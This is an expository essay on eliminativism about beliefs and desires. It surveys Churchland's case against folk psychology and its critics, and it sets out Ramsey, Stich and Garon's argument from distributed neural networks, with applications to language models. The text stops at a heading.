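# Eliminativism about Beliefs and Desires in the Light of Neural Networks

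## What beliefs, desires and neural networks are taken to be

Eliminativism in the philosophy of mind is the view that some of the mental states people ordinarily attribute to themselves and others, chiefly beliefs and desires, do not exist. James Cornman introduced the label "eliminative materialism" in 1968, but the idea is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Wilfrid Sellars had suggested in 1956 that people get their conception of the mind from a theoretical framework they inherit from their culture, not from directly inspecting their own minds. Sellars thought the framework was correct, but in the 1980s Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that it was badly wrong and that neuroscience would replace it. Artificial neural networks became part of the dispute when Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future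 of Folk Psychology*, argued that nobody has beliefs if human memory works like a certain kind of network, though they left open whether it does.

### Beliefs, desires and everyday psychology

In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. This explains her action by her belief that there is beer in the fridge and her desire that she have a beer. Each of these states has a proposition as its object. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Philosophers call states with propositions as their objects propositional attitudes and give their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. Hope, fear, doubt and intention have the same form, and people can have different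 attitudes to the same proposition, as when one person fears what another hopes for.

Beliefs and desires can fail in different ways. If the fridge turns out to be empty, Sydney's belief was mistaken, while her desire is merely unsatisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, whereas someone with a desire wants the world to match it. Many philosophers also tie desire closely to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire distinguishes those who take a desire to be a state that disposes its owner to act from those who take it to be a state whose function is to produce action, even if it sometimes fails to.

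Belief and desire both have numerical counterparts. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain today has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.25 in the proposition that it will rain today. The counterpart of desire is utility, which is higher for outcomes a person prefers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale, so a utility may represent only how a person ranks one outcome against another.

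Most of what anyone believes is out of mind at any given moment. A sleeper, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Many writers call this a standing or dispositional belief. It becomes an occurrent belief when something brings it to mind. Some philosophers add tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would accept at once because they follow easily from what she already believes. For example, few people have ever thought that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States, but nearly everyone would agree to it.

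Folk psychology is the everyday practice, or theory, of explaining what people do by their beliefs, desires and similar states. Much of it consists of rules of thumb, such as that someone who wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X will tend to do Y unless something interferes. Such rules depend on two features that common sense attributes to beliefs. First, beliefs have causes and effects. Seeing beer in the fridge causes Sydney to believe that it is there, and this belief, together with a desire for a beer, causes Sydney to go to the kitchen. Second, beliefs have content, meaning they are about something and can be true or false.

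Philosophers disagree about whether people who reason in this way are applying a theory. Those who think they are regard beliefs much as physicists once regarded atoms, as unobserved things that explain what anyone can observe. Things of that kind may turn out not to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on eliminative materialism argues that eliminativism requires much less than a theory, only that people have a concept of belief, that the concept sets some requirements, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them. Cherubs, for example, belong to no scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they exist.

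### Elimination, reduction and the example of weeds

When a better theory replaces a worse one, the things the old theory described may be kept or rejected. People once explained bizarre behaviour by demons. Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome include nothing like a malevolent spirit, so the right conclusion was that there are no demons. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, was also rejected.

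Ptolemy and his followers were also badly wrong about what the planets are and how they move. Copernicus and Galileo gave a better account of the same objects, and it would be something of a joke, as Ramsey and colleagues remark, to say they showed that Ptolemy's planets do not exist. Physicists also kept temperature, but reduced it to something in the newer theory when they found that in a gas it amounts to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In 1974 Steven Savitt introduced the distinction between ontologically conservative theory changes, which keep or reduce the old entities, and ontologically radical ones, which discard them.

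An eliminativist argument must therefore show both that folk psychology is a poor theory and that the better theory contains nothing that beliefs could turn out to be. Some early eliminativists missed the second requirement. Richard Rorty seemed in 1965 to hold both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes, and William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that these claims are inconsistent. If beliefs are brain states, then beliefs exist. It is harder to say how different the new theory's entities must be from the old ones before the old ones count as unreal. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule and call this a matter of judgment, and philosophers who disagree about when a word refers to anything will draw the line in different places.

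A weaker view, which the philosopher Edouard Machery calls scientific eliminativism, is that a category may pick out real things and still not belong in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of weeds. They are real plants, but botanists have no use for the category, because weeds belong to many unrelated botanical kinds and a plant counts as a weed largely because somebody does not want it there. Paul Griffiths has argued that emotion is a category of this sort, because the word covers both quick automatic reactions such as fear and slower states such as jealousy, which depend far more on thought and culture. Stephen Stich's 1983 book against belief also fits this view. He argued that scientific psychology should not sort mental states by what they are about, but noted that it would take more than this to show that beliefs do not exist.

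Critics of the weaker view reply that psychologists should not abandon a category merely because its members are of different kinds, or they would have to give up memory and inference too. William Ramsey also objects to the name. Doctors stopped speaking of "consumption" and began to speak of "tuberculosis" without denying that their patients had a disease, and he thinks changes of this sort should be called "kind dissolution" rather than eliminativism. His point about the label is fair, but it does not settle the substantive question, and a person can accept the weaker view while rejecting eliminativism about belief in the full sense.

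### How a neural network works

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, called units, with connections between them. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. To work out its activation, a unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, adds a constant of its own called the bias, and puts the total through some simple function *f*. For incoming activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the rule is

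*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*).

Suppose that two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and the third has a bias of 0.1. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.7. A common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the third unit's activation is 0.7.

Units usually form layers. Input units receive the data, one or more layers of hidden units process it, and output units give the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network for sorting photographs of faces by sex, with an input unit for the brightness of each pixel and two output units, "male" and "female".

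The weights of such a network start out as random numbers, so its first answers are useless. The trainers show the network a photograph, compare its output with the correct answer, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to that answer. They repeat this over a large set of examples, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. They usually calculate the adjustments by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output. If training goes well, the network also correctly classifies faces that were not among its examples.

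The trainers supply the inputs and the right answers. They do not specify what any hidden unit should represent, and after training it may represent nothing that a person could easily name. Whether anything inside a trained network deserves to be called a belief therefore has to be investigated. Ramsey and colleagues held that networks of one kind cannot contain beliefs, because common sense takes beliefs to be separate states that each have their own causal role (they call this propositional modularity), and those networks spread every item of information over many weights.

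A layer's activations can be described geometrically, as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. If a layer has three units whose activations for some input are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A different input gives a different point. The same arithmetic applies to a layer of four thousand units, whose activation space has four thousand dimensions.

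A direction in this space is also a list of numbers, one for each unit. To measure how far a point lies along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. For the point above and the direction (1, −1, 0), this gives 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. If photographs of people with glasses consistently land further along some direction than photographs of people without them, then the position along that direction carries information about glasses, even if no single unit does. Much of the recent search for beliefs inside networks is a search for such directions.

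The language models behind today's chatbots are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. In a typical layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and then a feed-forward network like those above works on each vector separately. Each of these steps adds its result to the vector it was given, so the vector accumulates information as it moves through the layers. At every layer, this activation vector is a point in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next, selects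 one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training again works by correcting errors, first in predicting the next token across an enormous quantity of text and then, in most cases, in giving the kinds of answers the developers want.

Chalmers suggests that a network's occurrent attitudes would lie in its activations and its standing attitudes in its weights. The match is only rough. If a user mentions her sister's name at the start of a long conversation, the name never enters the weights, but the model can keep it in the activations for those early tokens, unused until it is needed to answer a later question.

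### Three separate questions

Three questions are easily confused: whether human beings have beliefs, whether AI systems have them, and whether "belief" is a good category for science. An answer to one rarely settles the others.

A network might lack beliefs even if folk psychology is true of people. Ramsey and colleagues therefore limited their argument to networks proposed as models of human cognition. An engineer who builds a language model to answer questions is not proposing an account of human memory, and finding no separate beliefs in the model would not cast doubt on Sydney's reasons for going to the fridge. Applying the result to people would require evidence that brains store information in the same way. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Backpropagation takes a vast number of small corrections, while a child who sees one Segway and hears its name knows what a Segway is.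 (A language model can also pick up a new word from its prompt, but without any change to its weights.) It is also unclear whether the brain has the backward connections that backpropagation would require.

Conversely, a robot could meet a strict standard for having beliefs even if nothing in a human head did. It might store a sentence in its own internal code for each thing it takes to be true, and retrieve the one about water when somebody asks what water is made of.

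People also deny beliefs to AI systems for reasons unrelated to eliminativism. Beliefs are usually understood as mental states, and Chalmers observes that it is highly controversial whether these systems have minds. He prefers to speak of their "models" and "goals", terms that apply even to a thermostat set to 70 degrees. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, thermostats and chess computers counted as having beliefs in the older literature only on theories that treat belief as a disposition to behave in certain ways. Language models may count as having beliefs on a wider range of theories if their inner representations are complex enough.

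Beliefs could be as real as weeds, in people and machines alike, and still be of no use to scientific psychology. Or there could be no beliefs, and scientists might still speak of them because it is convenient, a stance philosophers call instrumentalism.

There are four positions in the debate. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist. Paul Churchland defended this view in 1981, arguing that folk psychology is a failing theory. Realists such as Jerry Fodor hold that beliefs and desires are inner states that have content and cause what people do. On the architecture-neutral view, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed in different ways, having beliefs means showing the right patterns of behaviour, and a brain or a network of almost any design might show them. Revisionists expect some of the everyday conception to survive and sharper categories to replace the rest.

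## The case that folk psychology is a failing theory

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) judged folk psychology as a scientific theory, by what it explains, whether it is improving and how well it fits with the rest of science. He concluded that it does so badly on all three that neuroscience may one day displace it, along with the beliefs and desires it describes. Philosophers still dispute whether folk psychology is a theory at all, but the critics below mostly grant that it is.

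### Laws about propositions

Physicists describe objects with phrases such as "has a mass of *n* kilograms", in which a number takes the place of *n*. This lets them state laws that cover every number at once. For any object and any numbers *m* and *f*, if the object has a mass of *m* kilograms and a net force of *f* newtons acts on it, it accelerates at *f*/*m* metres per second squared. A two-kilogram object under a net force of ten newtons therefore accelerates at five metres per second squared.

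Churchland pointed out that "believes that *p*" works in the same way, except that a proposition takes the place of the number. He wrote out several laws of folk psychology in logical notation. In plain words, two of them are:

- If someone believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion, distraction and so on, she also believes that *q*.
- If someone hopes that *p* and discovers that *p*, she is pleased that *p*.

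Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, will therefore believe that the match is off. This prediction depends on a logical relation between propositions, just as the prediction about the two-kilogram object depends on an arithmetical relation between numbers.

Churchland held that being directed at propositions is only a feature of folk psychology's concepts, with a close counterpart in physics, though many philosophers had thought it sets minds apart from everything physical. He also denied that introspection could protect beliefs from criticism. In his view, a person who notices her own belief is applying to herself the theory she applies to everyone else. She may feel certain and still be wrong, as people were when they saw the heavens turn around them every day.

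### What folk psychology leaves unexplained

Churchland conceded that ordinary people predict one another's behaviour remarkably well, but complained that they can explain very little else about the mind. Folk psychology does not explain why people sleep, what mental illness is, or why some people are more intelligent than others. It also does not explain how a fielder runs to the spot where a ball will land, how the brain gets a three-dimensional scene from two flat retinal images, or how memory finds the right item so quickly.

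Churchland's best example was learning. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs. But babies and animals learn a great deal without language, and Churchland argued that a child has to learn how to form and handle propositional attitudes, so the child cannot acquire this skill by using it. Jerry Fodor had a possible answer, which was that infants think in an inborn code structured like a language and so have propositional attitudes from the start. Paul Churchland referred readers to Patricia Churchland's 1978 criticism of this answer.

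Patricia Kitcher defended psychology's use of beliefs and desires in 1984. Horgan and Woodward (1985) answered Churchland point by point in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*. They saw no reason why a theory of ordinary human actions should also cover sleep, vision or muscular coordination. Scientists have often been wrong about which facts belong together. Early writers on optics were under pressure to explain facts that concern the physiology and psychology of vision, and the subject suffered for it. Lavoisier's critics complained that his chemistry covered the compounds metals form but not why metals shine.

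This answer works well for sleep and fly balls, but less well for memory and learning, because folk psychology does claim to describe remembering that something is so and coming to believe it. Even here, Churchland's argument shows less than he needed. Suppose that infants acquire the ability to have beliefs through a process that involves no beliefs. Folk psychology would then fail to explain that process, but it could still be right that older children and adults have beliefs. Similarly, economists can explain prices by what buyers and sellers do without explaining how children learn to count.

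### Twenty-five centuries without progress

Churchland described the history of folk psychology as one of "retreat, infertility, and decadence". People once literally attributed anger to the wind, jealousy to the moon and fury to the sea. Over the last two or three thousand years they have confined such explanations to human beings and the higher animals. Churchland argued that we still explain one another much as the Greeks did, and scarcely better than Sophocles did.

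Churchland called folk psychology a stagnant or degenerating research programme, and said it had been one for millennia. He borrowed the term "degenerating" from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists should judge a research programme (a series of theories with a shared core) by its record over time. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only patch it to fit facts others have found.

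The label does not fit folk psychology very well, because Lakatos was writing about people who are trying to improve a theory, and most people who use folk psychology are not. Horgan and Woodward compare them to historians and detectives, who apply generalisations to particular cases rather than trying to discover new ones. People have made little progress in a thousand years or more at judging that a rock broke a pot, or that a camel died for lack of water, but that is no reason to think such judgments false. Horgan and Woodward also doubt that folk psychology has stood still. They suggest that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were more inclined than those in the twentieth to explain behaviour by fixed character, and that people now appeal more to circumstances and unconscious motives.

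The Churchlands also argued from history, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Folk physics, folk biology and folk ideas about disease all proved badly mistaken, and the mind is a harder subject than any of these, so it would be surprising if common sense had got it right. McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, adds that long use is no sign of truth, since experiments show that many people's intuitions about moving objects still match late medieval physics. But folk theories have mostly failed as accounts of hidden mechanisms, while people were right about particular everyday causes. Belief-desire explanation resembles both, because "She went to the fridge because she wanted a beer" is a judgment about a particular cause, but one that nobody can see.

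Scientific psychology is a better place to look for progress. Horgan and Woodward cite cognitive dissonance theory, according to which people tend to reduce conflicts among their beliefs or between their beliefs and their actions. They say that such theories, built on states much like beliefs and desires, have led to surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. *Attribution, Content, and Method* similarly argues that the states psycholinguists posit are continuous with those of everyday psychology.

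Churchland would not have accepted this defence because, as McCauley notes, he meant his arguments to count equally against cognitive psychology. But he cannot accuse a science of stagnation when it keeps making successful new predictions. Horgan and Woodward compare this to rejecting modern physical theories of force because ordinary people's notions of pushing and pulling have not advanced. An eliminativist would do better to argue that the states cognitive psychology posits are not really beliefs.

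### Isolation from the other sciences

Churchland thought folk psychology's worst failing was its poor fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together give a single, still very incomplete account of what human beings are and how they behave. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account, and he saw little prospect of reducing them to anything that does. In a reduction, scientists match the terms of the old theory with terms of the new one, so that the new theory yields close counterparts of the old theory's main principles. Churchland allowed that the match can be more or less close, but he expected the one between beliefs and brain states to be too poor to count as a reduction.

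Patricia Churchland developed the argument from neuroscience in her 1986 book *Neurophilosophy*. Many philosophers think beliefs have parts and a structure, as sentences do. The belief that the president dislikes terrorists differs from the belief that terrorists dislike the president, although both involve the same concepts. Neuroscientists find cells that fire at different rates and activity that spreads between groups of cells, and Churchland argued that it is hard to see where anything resembling a sentence could be. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, had replied to this sort of argument in 1984 that an engineer would not find a computer program by examining the wiring either.

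Lancaster University's *Theoretical co-evolution* describes one of the central ideas of *Neurophilosophy*, that theories at different levels can force corrections in each other until some degree of reduction becomes possible. On this view, psychologists don't simply have to wait for neuroscience. If they and neuroscientists keep adjusting their theories to one another, the notion of belief might survive in a much-revised form that matches something in the brain. They would then have to decide whether it was still a notion of belief.

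Horgan and Woodward agree with Churchland that a neat reduction is unlikely, but they deny that this makes folk psychology false. Donald Davidson had argued that each particular mental event is a particular event in the brain, even though no law connects kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Similarly, every purchase is some physical event, such as handing over coins or tapping a card, but physicists have no description that fits all purchases and nothing else. Nobody concludes from this that purchases are unreal. Horgan and Woodward call Churchland's inference fallacious because it ignores the possibility that mental events are like this, and they are right that irreducibility alone does not show that folk psychology is false.

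Churchland did not rest his case on irreducibility alone, and his official conclusion was cautious. He said that a theory with such a record was "a serious candidate for outright elimination", that a successful reduction could not be ruled out, and that he was exploring a possibility. He was bolder when he called folk psychology "quite probably" false. William Lycan, an opponent, observes that nobody accepts eliminativism about belief without qualification and that its defenders treat it as a good bet. Churchland later became more cautious still. *Brainwork*, McCauley's (1993) review of Churchland's 1989 collection, found him relaxing his eliminativism at various points. *Beyond Eliminative Materialism* argues that his later work committed him to a pragmatic pluralism, on which science does not describe anything more real than other ways of thinking do, and that he could therefore no longer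 call folk psychology false in any significant sense.

### The alchemists' defence

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, had a reply to the charge that folk psychology is isolated from the rest of science. If a belief is any state with certain causes and effects, then brains, computers and Martians might all have beliefs without sharing any physical feature. Failing to find beliefs in neuroscience would then be no more of a problem than failing to find purchases in physics. Churchland answered that alchemists could have defended their theory in the same way.

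One version of alchemy explains the behaviour of ordinary matter by four spirits: mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. Mercury, for example, makes metals shiny and able to melt. Churchland imagines that this theory survived long enough to become common sense, and that a clever alchemist then had to defend it against the chemistry of Lavoisier and Dalton. The alchemist says that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to reflect light, to melt when heated and to combine with other matter in certain ways. Any material with those dispositions qualifies, whatever its atoms are like. The alchemist concludes that alchemy describes an abstract level of organisation that chemists cannot discredit, and that alchemists can even make "gold", provided the word covers anything that behaves enough like gold.

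This defence would have preserved a thoroughly bad theory, and Churchland thought the same defence could be made for phlogiston or the four humours. He allowed that minds might be a matter of abstract organisation, but denied that we are entitled to assume beliefs and desires are the right description of it. The story shows that an abstract theory can be false, but not that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy.

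The parallel with alchemy is weak in one respect. Churchland said that alchemists owed their practical successes to skills they learned as apprentices and very little to their theory. Our success in predicting behaviour seems to depend more on folk psychology itself. Someone who has never met Sydney, but knows that she wants a beer and that she thinks there is one in the fridge, can predict where she will go. Churchland suggested that such success may owe a lot to applying the theory selectively and forcing interpretations to fit it, but he needed to show this in detail and did not. Fodor later made predictive success central to his case for beliefs.

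McCauley objects that the story involves a different kind of change. Alchemy and chemistry were successive theories of the same subject at the same level, and scientists do abandon one such theory for another. Psychology and neuroscience study people at different levels at the same time, and McCauley argues that when theories at different levels do not match, scientists need not eliminate either. A follower of Churchland could reply that the alchemist in the story also claims a level of his own, so nobody should grant a theory its own level just because its defenders ask for one. This reply is fair, but psychologists have a much stronger claim to one, because neuroscientists rely on psychological experiments to find out what a brain region does. McCauley himself thinks it reasonable to expect that common-sense psychology will eventually disappear, and on his account its natural replacement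 would be a better psychology.

Lycan objects to comparisons with alchemy and witchcraft on other grounds. Every normal person believes every day that somebody wants or thinks something, and alchemy was never common sense in that way. He allows that science can overturn common sense, as it did when people learned that the earth moves, but he argues that no scientific finding by itself implies that there are no beliefs. The eliminativist always also needs a philosophical premise about what beliefs would have to be, and Lycan finds any such premise less plausible than the claim that Granny wants a beer. His point is strong against a quick argument from neuroscience, but it would be weaker if scientists had a theory that predicted Granny's behaviour better without mentioning what she wants.

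### Whether learning machines strengthen the case

In 1981 Churchland had no worked-out theory to replace folk psychology, but he sketched a few deliberately speculative possibilities. In one, neuroscientists describe a person's cognitive state as a "solid" in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence she would assent to is a one-dimensional projection of that solid, like a shadow on a wall, and leaves out most of the information about her state. From about 1986 he took artificial neural networks as a more definite model and based his own theory of content on them.

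Matthew Brown, whose dissertation Churchland supervised, argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that Churchland's work on neural networks applies well to current AI. He concedes that deep learning and transformers came after Churchland's major works, but thinks the differences matter little philosophically because the new systems still consist of layers of units with weighted connections. He also thinks that people who deny that language models reason or understand often rely on folk psychology, since they assume that reasoning must proceed in orderly, sentence-like steps. If Churchland is right, reasoning is transforming one pattern of activation into another, which language models do.

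The success of these networks does support Churchland's complaint about learning. In 1981 he could only speculate that learning might work without sentence-like representations, but many networks now learn by a procedure that does not start from them. The rule for training a network to recognise faces, for example, does not refer to propositions. This makes it harder to defend Fodor's inborn code as the only possible explanation of how learning begins.

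It gives less support to the claim that people have no beliefs. Horgan and Woodward's point about scope still applies, since a good theory of how a system recognises faces need not compete with an explanation of why Sydney went to the fridge. A training rule defined without reference to propositions may also produce a network whose states represent them.

In Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Dr. Patricia Churchland*, Churchland says that artificial neural networks resemble brains more than a programmed computer does because they learn from examples, though in a vastly simpler way than brains do. She is impressed that Google's language model LaMDA could hold a reasonable conversation and recognise nonsense questions, and says that such systems far surpass older programming methods. But she also stresses that brains are very different. An artificial network works a little like the cortex is believed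 to, and a cortex without the older brain structures beneath it could not swat a fly. She hopes the networks will reveal principles of learning that brains share, but she does not argue that language models show there are no beliefs.

She also remarks that controlling a body has proved harder for AI than using language. This fits Paul Churchland's 1981 view that language is a late and fairly superficial skill, which a brain picks up because it can already do much more. But language models are an awkward example for him. Brown notes that the networks Churchland discussed usually took in images or sounds, whereas a language model learns about the world at second hand, through a medium Churchland distrusted. Such a model has no earlier ability to see and move on which to build its language. If any neural network is likely to have developed something like propositional attitudes, it is one trained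 on billions of sentences.

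## The argument that distributed networks contain no separate beliefs

Churchland judged folk psychology by its record. Ramsey and colleagues gave an argument that does not depend on folk psychology having failed at anything. They asked what people ordinarily take beliefs to be like, and described a type of neural network in which nothing fits that description. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, there are no beliefs.

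In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon thought it too early to tell whether human memory works as a distributed network. They argued that if it does, beliefs do not exist. Someone confident of connectionism, the approach that models thinking with neural networks, can use this argument to conclude that there are no beliefs. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd can infer instead that human memory is not such a network. For this reason, Ramsey, Stich and Garon expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two critics of connectionism, to like the argument. *Belief and cognitive architecture* (1992) describes Fodor making the opposite use of the link between belief and the structure of the mind, defending the reality of beliefs by appeal to the plausibility of models in which the mind manipulates symbols.

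### What common sense requires

Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help cause other such states and, ultimately, behaviour. A state is functionally discrete if it can appear, disappear, act or stay inactive independently of the others. It is semantically interpretable if it has content that a sentence could express. Ramsey and colleagues think common sense commits us to all of this, and they use three stories to support the claim about discreteness.

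Most people can make sense of a story in which Henry wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. Ramsey and colleagues mean that a single belief can appear or disappear while the rest stay as they were, once a person has the necessary background knowledge. They do not mean that a belief could exist all alone, since nobody could believe this about the keys without knowing something about cars and refrigerators.

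Alice went to her office. She wanted to send some e-mail, which she could do there, and to talk to her research assistant, whom she expected to find there. According to common sense, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though she also wanted to send e-mail and might have gone for that reason if she had not wanted to see him.

Inspector Clouseau is questioning a butler, who claims he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the morning train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about which one he used, or whether he used both, even if nobody ever finds out.

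Most older psychological models of memory fit these stories easily. In Collins and Quillian's "semantic networks", which are diagrams of linked concepts rather than neural networks, each remembered proposition has its own node. To delete "cats have paws", the modeller removes one node and its links. When the model answers a question, activation spreads along only some links, so anyone can check whether it reached that proposition.

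### The networks the argument covers

Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to networks that meet three conditions:

- The network's encoding of information in its weights and biases is widely distributed, so that no particular part of it holds a particular proposition.
- The individual hidden units do not stand for anything that a person could comfortably name. They are "subsymbolic", in a term they take from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky.
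- The modeller offers the network as a model of cognition itself, and not merely of the machinery on which cognition runs.

The last condition matters because a network that is only the hardware for a mind that manipulates symbols gives us no more reason to deny that beliefs exist than a computer's transistors give us to deny that it has files. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionist models could be nothing more than such hardware, as Corbi (1993) explains in *Classical and Connectionist Models*. Many connectionists disagreed. Smolensky compared networks and symbolic models to quantum and classical mechanics, which are competing explanations of the same things, with quantum mechanics more accurate over a wider range.

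Ramsey and colleagues accept Smolensky's point about levels but worry about his example, because physicists arguably kept most of the things that classical mechanics described. They prefer the example of heat. The caloric theory, which treated heat as an elastic fluid, also competed directly with the kinetic theory, and physicists discarded the fluid when they accepted the kinetic theory. Both examples involve two theories at one level, so Ramsey and colleagues could not use the third condition to determine which of them the case of belief resembles, and needed to look inside a network.

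### Network A

They trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen simple propositions about animals are true. It has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training set 73 numbers: 64 weights between the input and hidden units, four weights between the hidden units and the output unit, and a bias for each of the five hidden and output units.

Each proposition goes in as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. The first eight digits stand for the animal and the last eight for the property, as in these four of the sixteen:

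| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 (false) |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

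Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only that. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units. A unit at zero contributes nothing, so 32 of the 64 input weights help to produce the answer, together with the four output weights and all five biases. "Cats have fur" also switches on eight units, six of them the same, so 24 of those 32 weights are used for both propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer. If human memory were like this, there would be no fact about which belief Clouseau used.

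The choice of codes makes Network A a weaker illustration than it looks. In the training set, every property that belongs to dogs or cats has a code with at least four ones, and every property that belongs to fish has a code with two. A network could therefore get all sixteen propositions right by checking only two things: whether the animal is a fish, and whether the property's code has at least four ones. It would answer "true" when exactly one of these holds. The same rule gives the right answers for cats' legs and cats' scales. Network A may have learned something else, but if it learned a rule like this one, it did not need to store sixteen separate facts. Henry's memory of his keys would be a harder test, because he has no general rule for working out where he put them.

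### Network B and the people who believe that dogs have fur

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding this proposition would mean adding one node. But Networks A and B differed in many of their weights and biases, and no identifiable part of Network B corresponded to the new proposition.

Comparing the two networks is not a very clean test. Training normally starts from random weights, and two networks with different starting weights will usually end up different even if their training sets are identical. Many of the differences between A and B may therefore have nothing to do with the seventeenth proposition. It would be better to teach the extra proposition to a network that is already trained and see what changes, or to try to remove one fact and see what else is lost. Researchers have since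 done such editing experiments on language models.

The two networks also support a second argument, which Fodor suggested to Ramsey and colleagues. In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a psychological kind. They may differ in every other way, but we expect them to say certain things and draw certain conclusions because they share this belief. Networks A and B could both model such a person, and so could any number of others trained on slightly more or fewer propositions. Described in terms of units, weights and biases, these networks share nothing that would support a general law. For a connectionist psychologist, they form only a "chaotically disjunctive set", a group that can be described only by listing its members.

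A critic can reply that two computers may share a program despite having quite different circuits. Ramsey and colleagues could answer that their third condition leaves no further program to find, because the network is already the psychological theory. But even if the network is the psychological theory, its individual weights may not be the right terms for stating psychological laws. Two networks with very different weights might arrange their activations in similar ways, and a psychologist could frame laws about that arrangement. This second argument therefore depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for common features above the level of single weights.

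### Where else the beliefs might be

Some critics doubted that networks like these could be serious models of memory. Daniel Dennett and others thought they might not scale up to thousands of propositions. Other critics objected that people can learn where the keys are from a single remark, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that their claim was only conditional, so if no such network is a good model of human memory, "we win by default". This is logically correct, but a conditional that is true only because its antecedent is false gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs. The worry about scale, at least, now looks mistaken, since neural networks answer questions about far more than a few thousand facts.

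Other critics suggested that the network does store its propositions separately, but in a form that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that a list of what every memory address contains would not make it obvious where the sentence is. Someone who understood the system could still delete that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues had no proof that networks contain nothing similar, and they conceded that "if such a covert system were discovered, then our argument would be seriously undermined". They thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely, not just possible. This was reasonable in 1990, because hardly anyone had tools for finding such a code.

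Some critics suggested that a belief may be a point in a network's activation space, since each proposition has its own point. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues replied that this leaves out standing beliefs, the thousands of beliefs that people have even when they are not using them, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials. Network A has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while that sentence is its input.

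A disposition to produce the pattern would last longer than the pattern itself. Network A is always disposed to produce that pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Ned Block and Frank Jackson both suggested something like this. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions endure but denied that they can act separately, as beliefs can. Clouseau's belief about the train can have an effect while his belief about the hotel has none. Network A's dispositions to respond to different inputs depend on the same weights, and they could make no sense of the idea that one disposition was having an effect and another was not.

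The claim that distributed networks contain no separate beliefs is the most important step in the argument. Lasting states are easy to find in a network, since the weights do not change when it is idle. It is harder to explain how one stored item could have an effect without the others when they share the same weights.

### Clark's test

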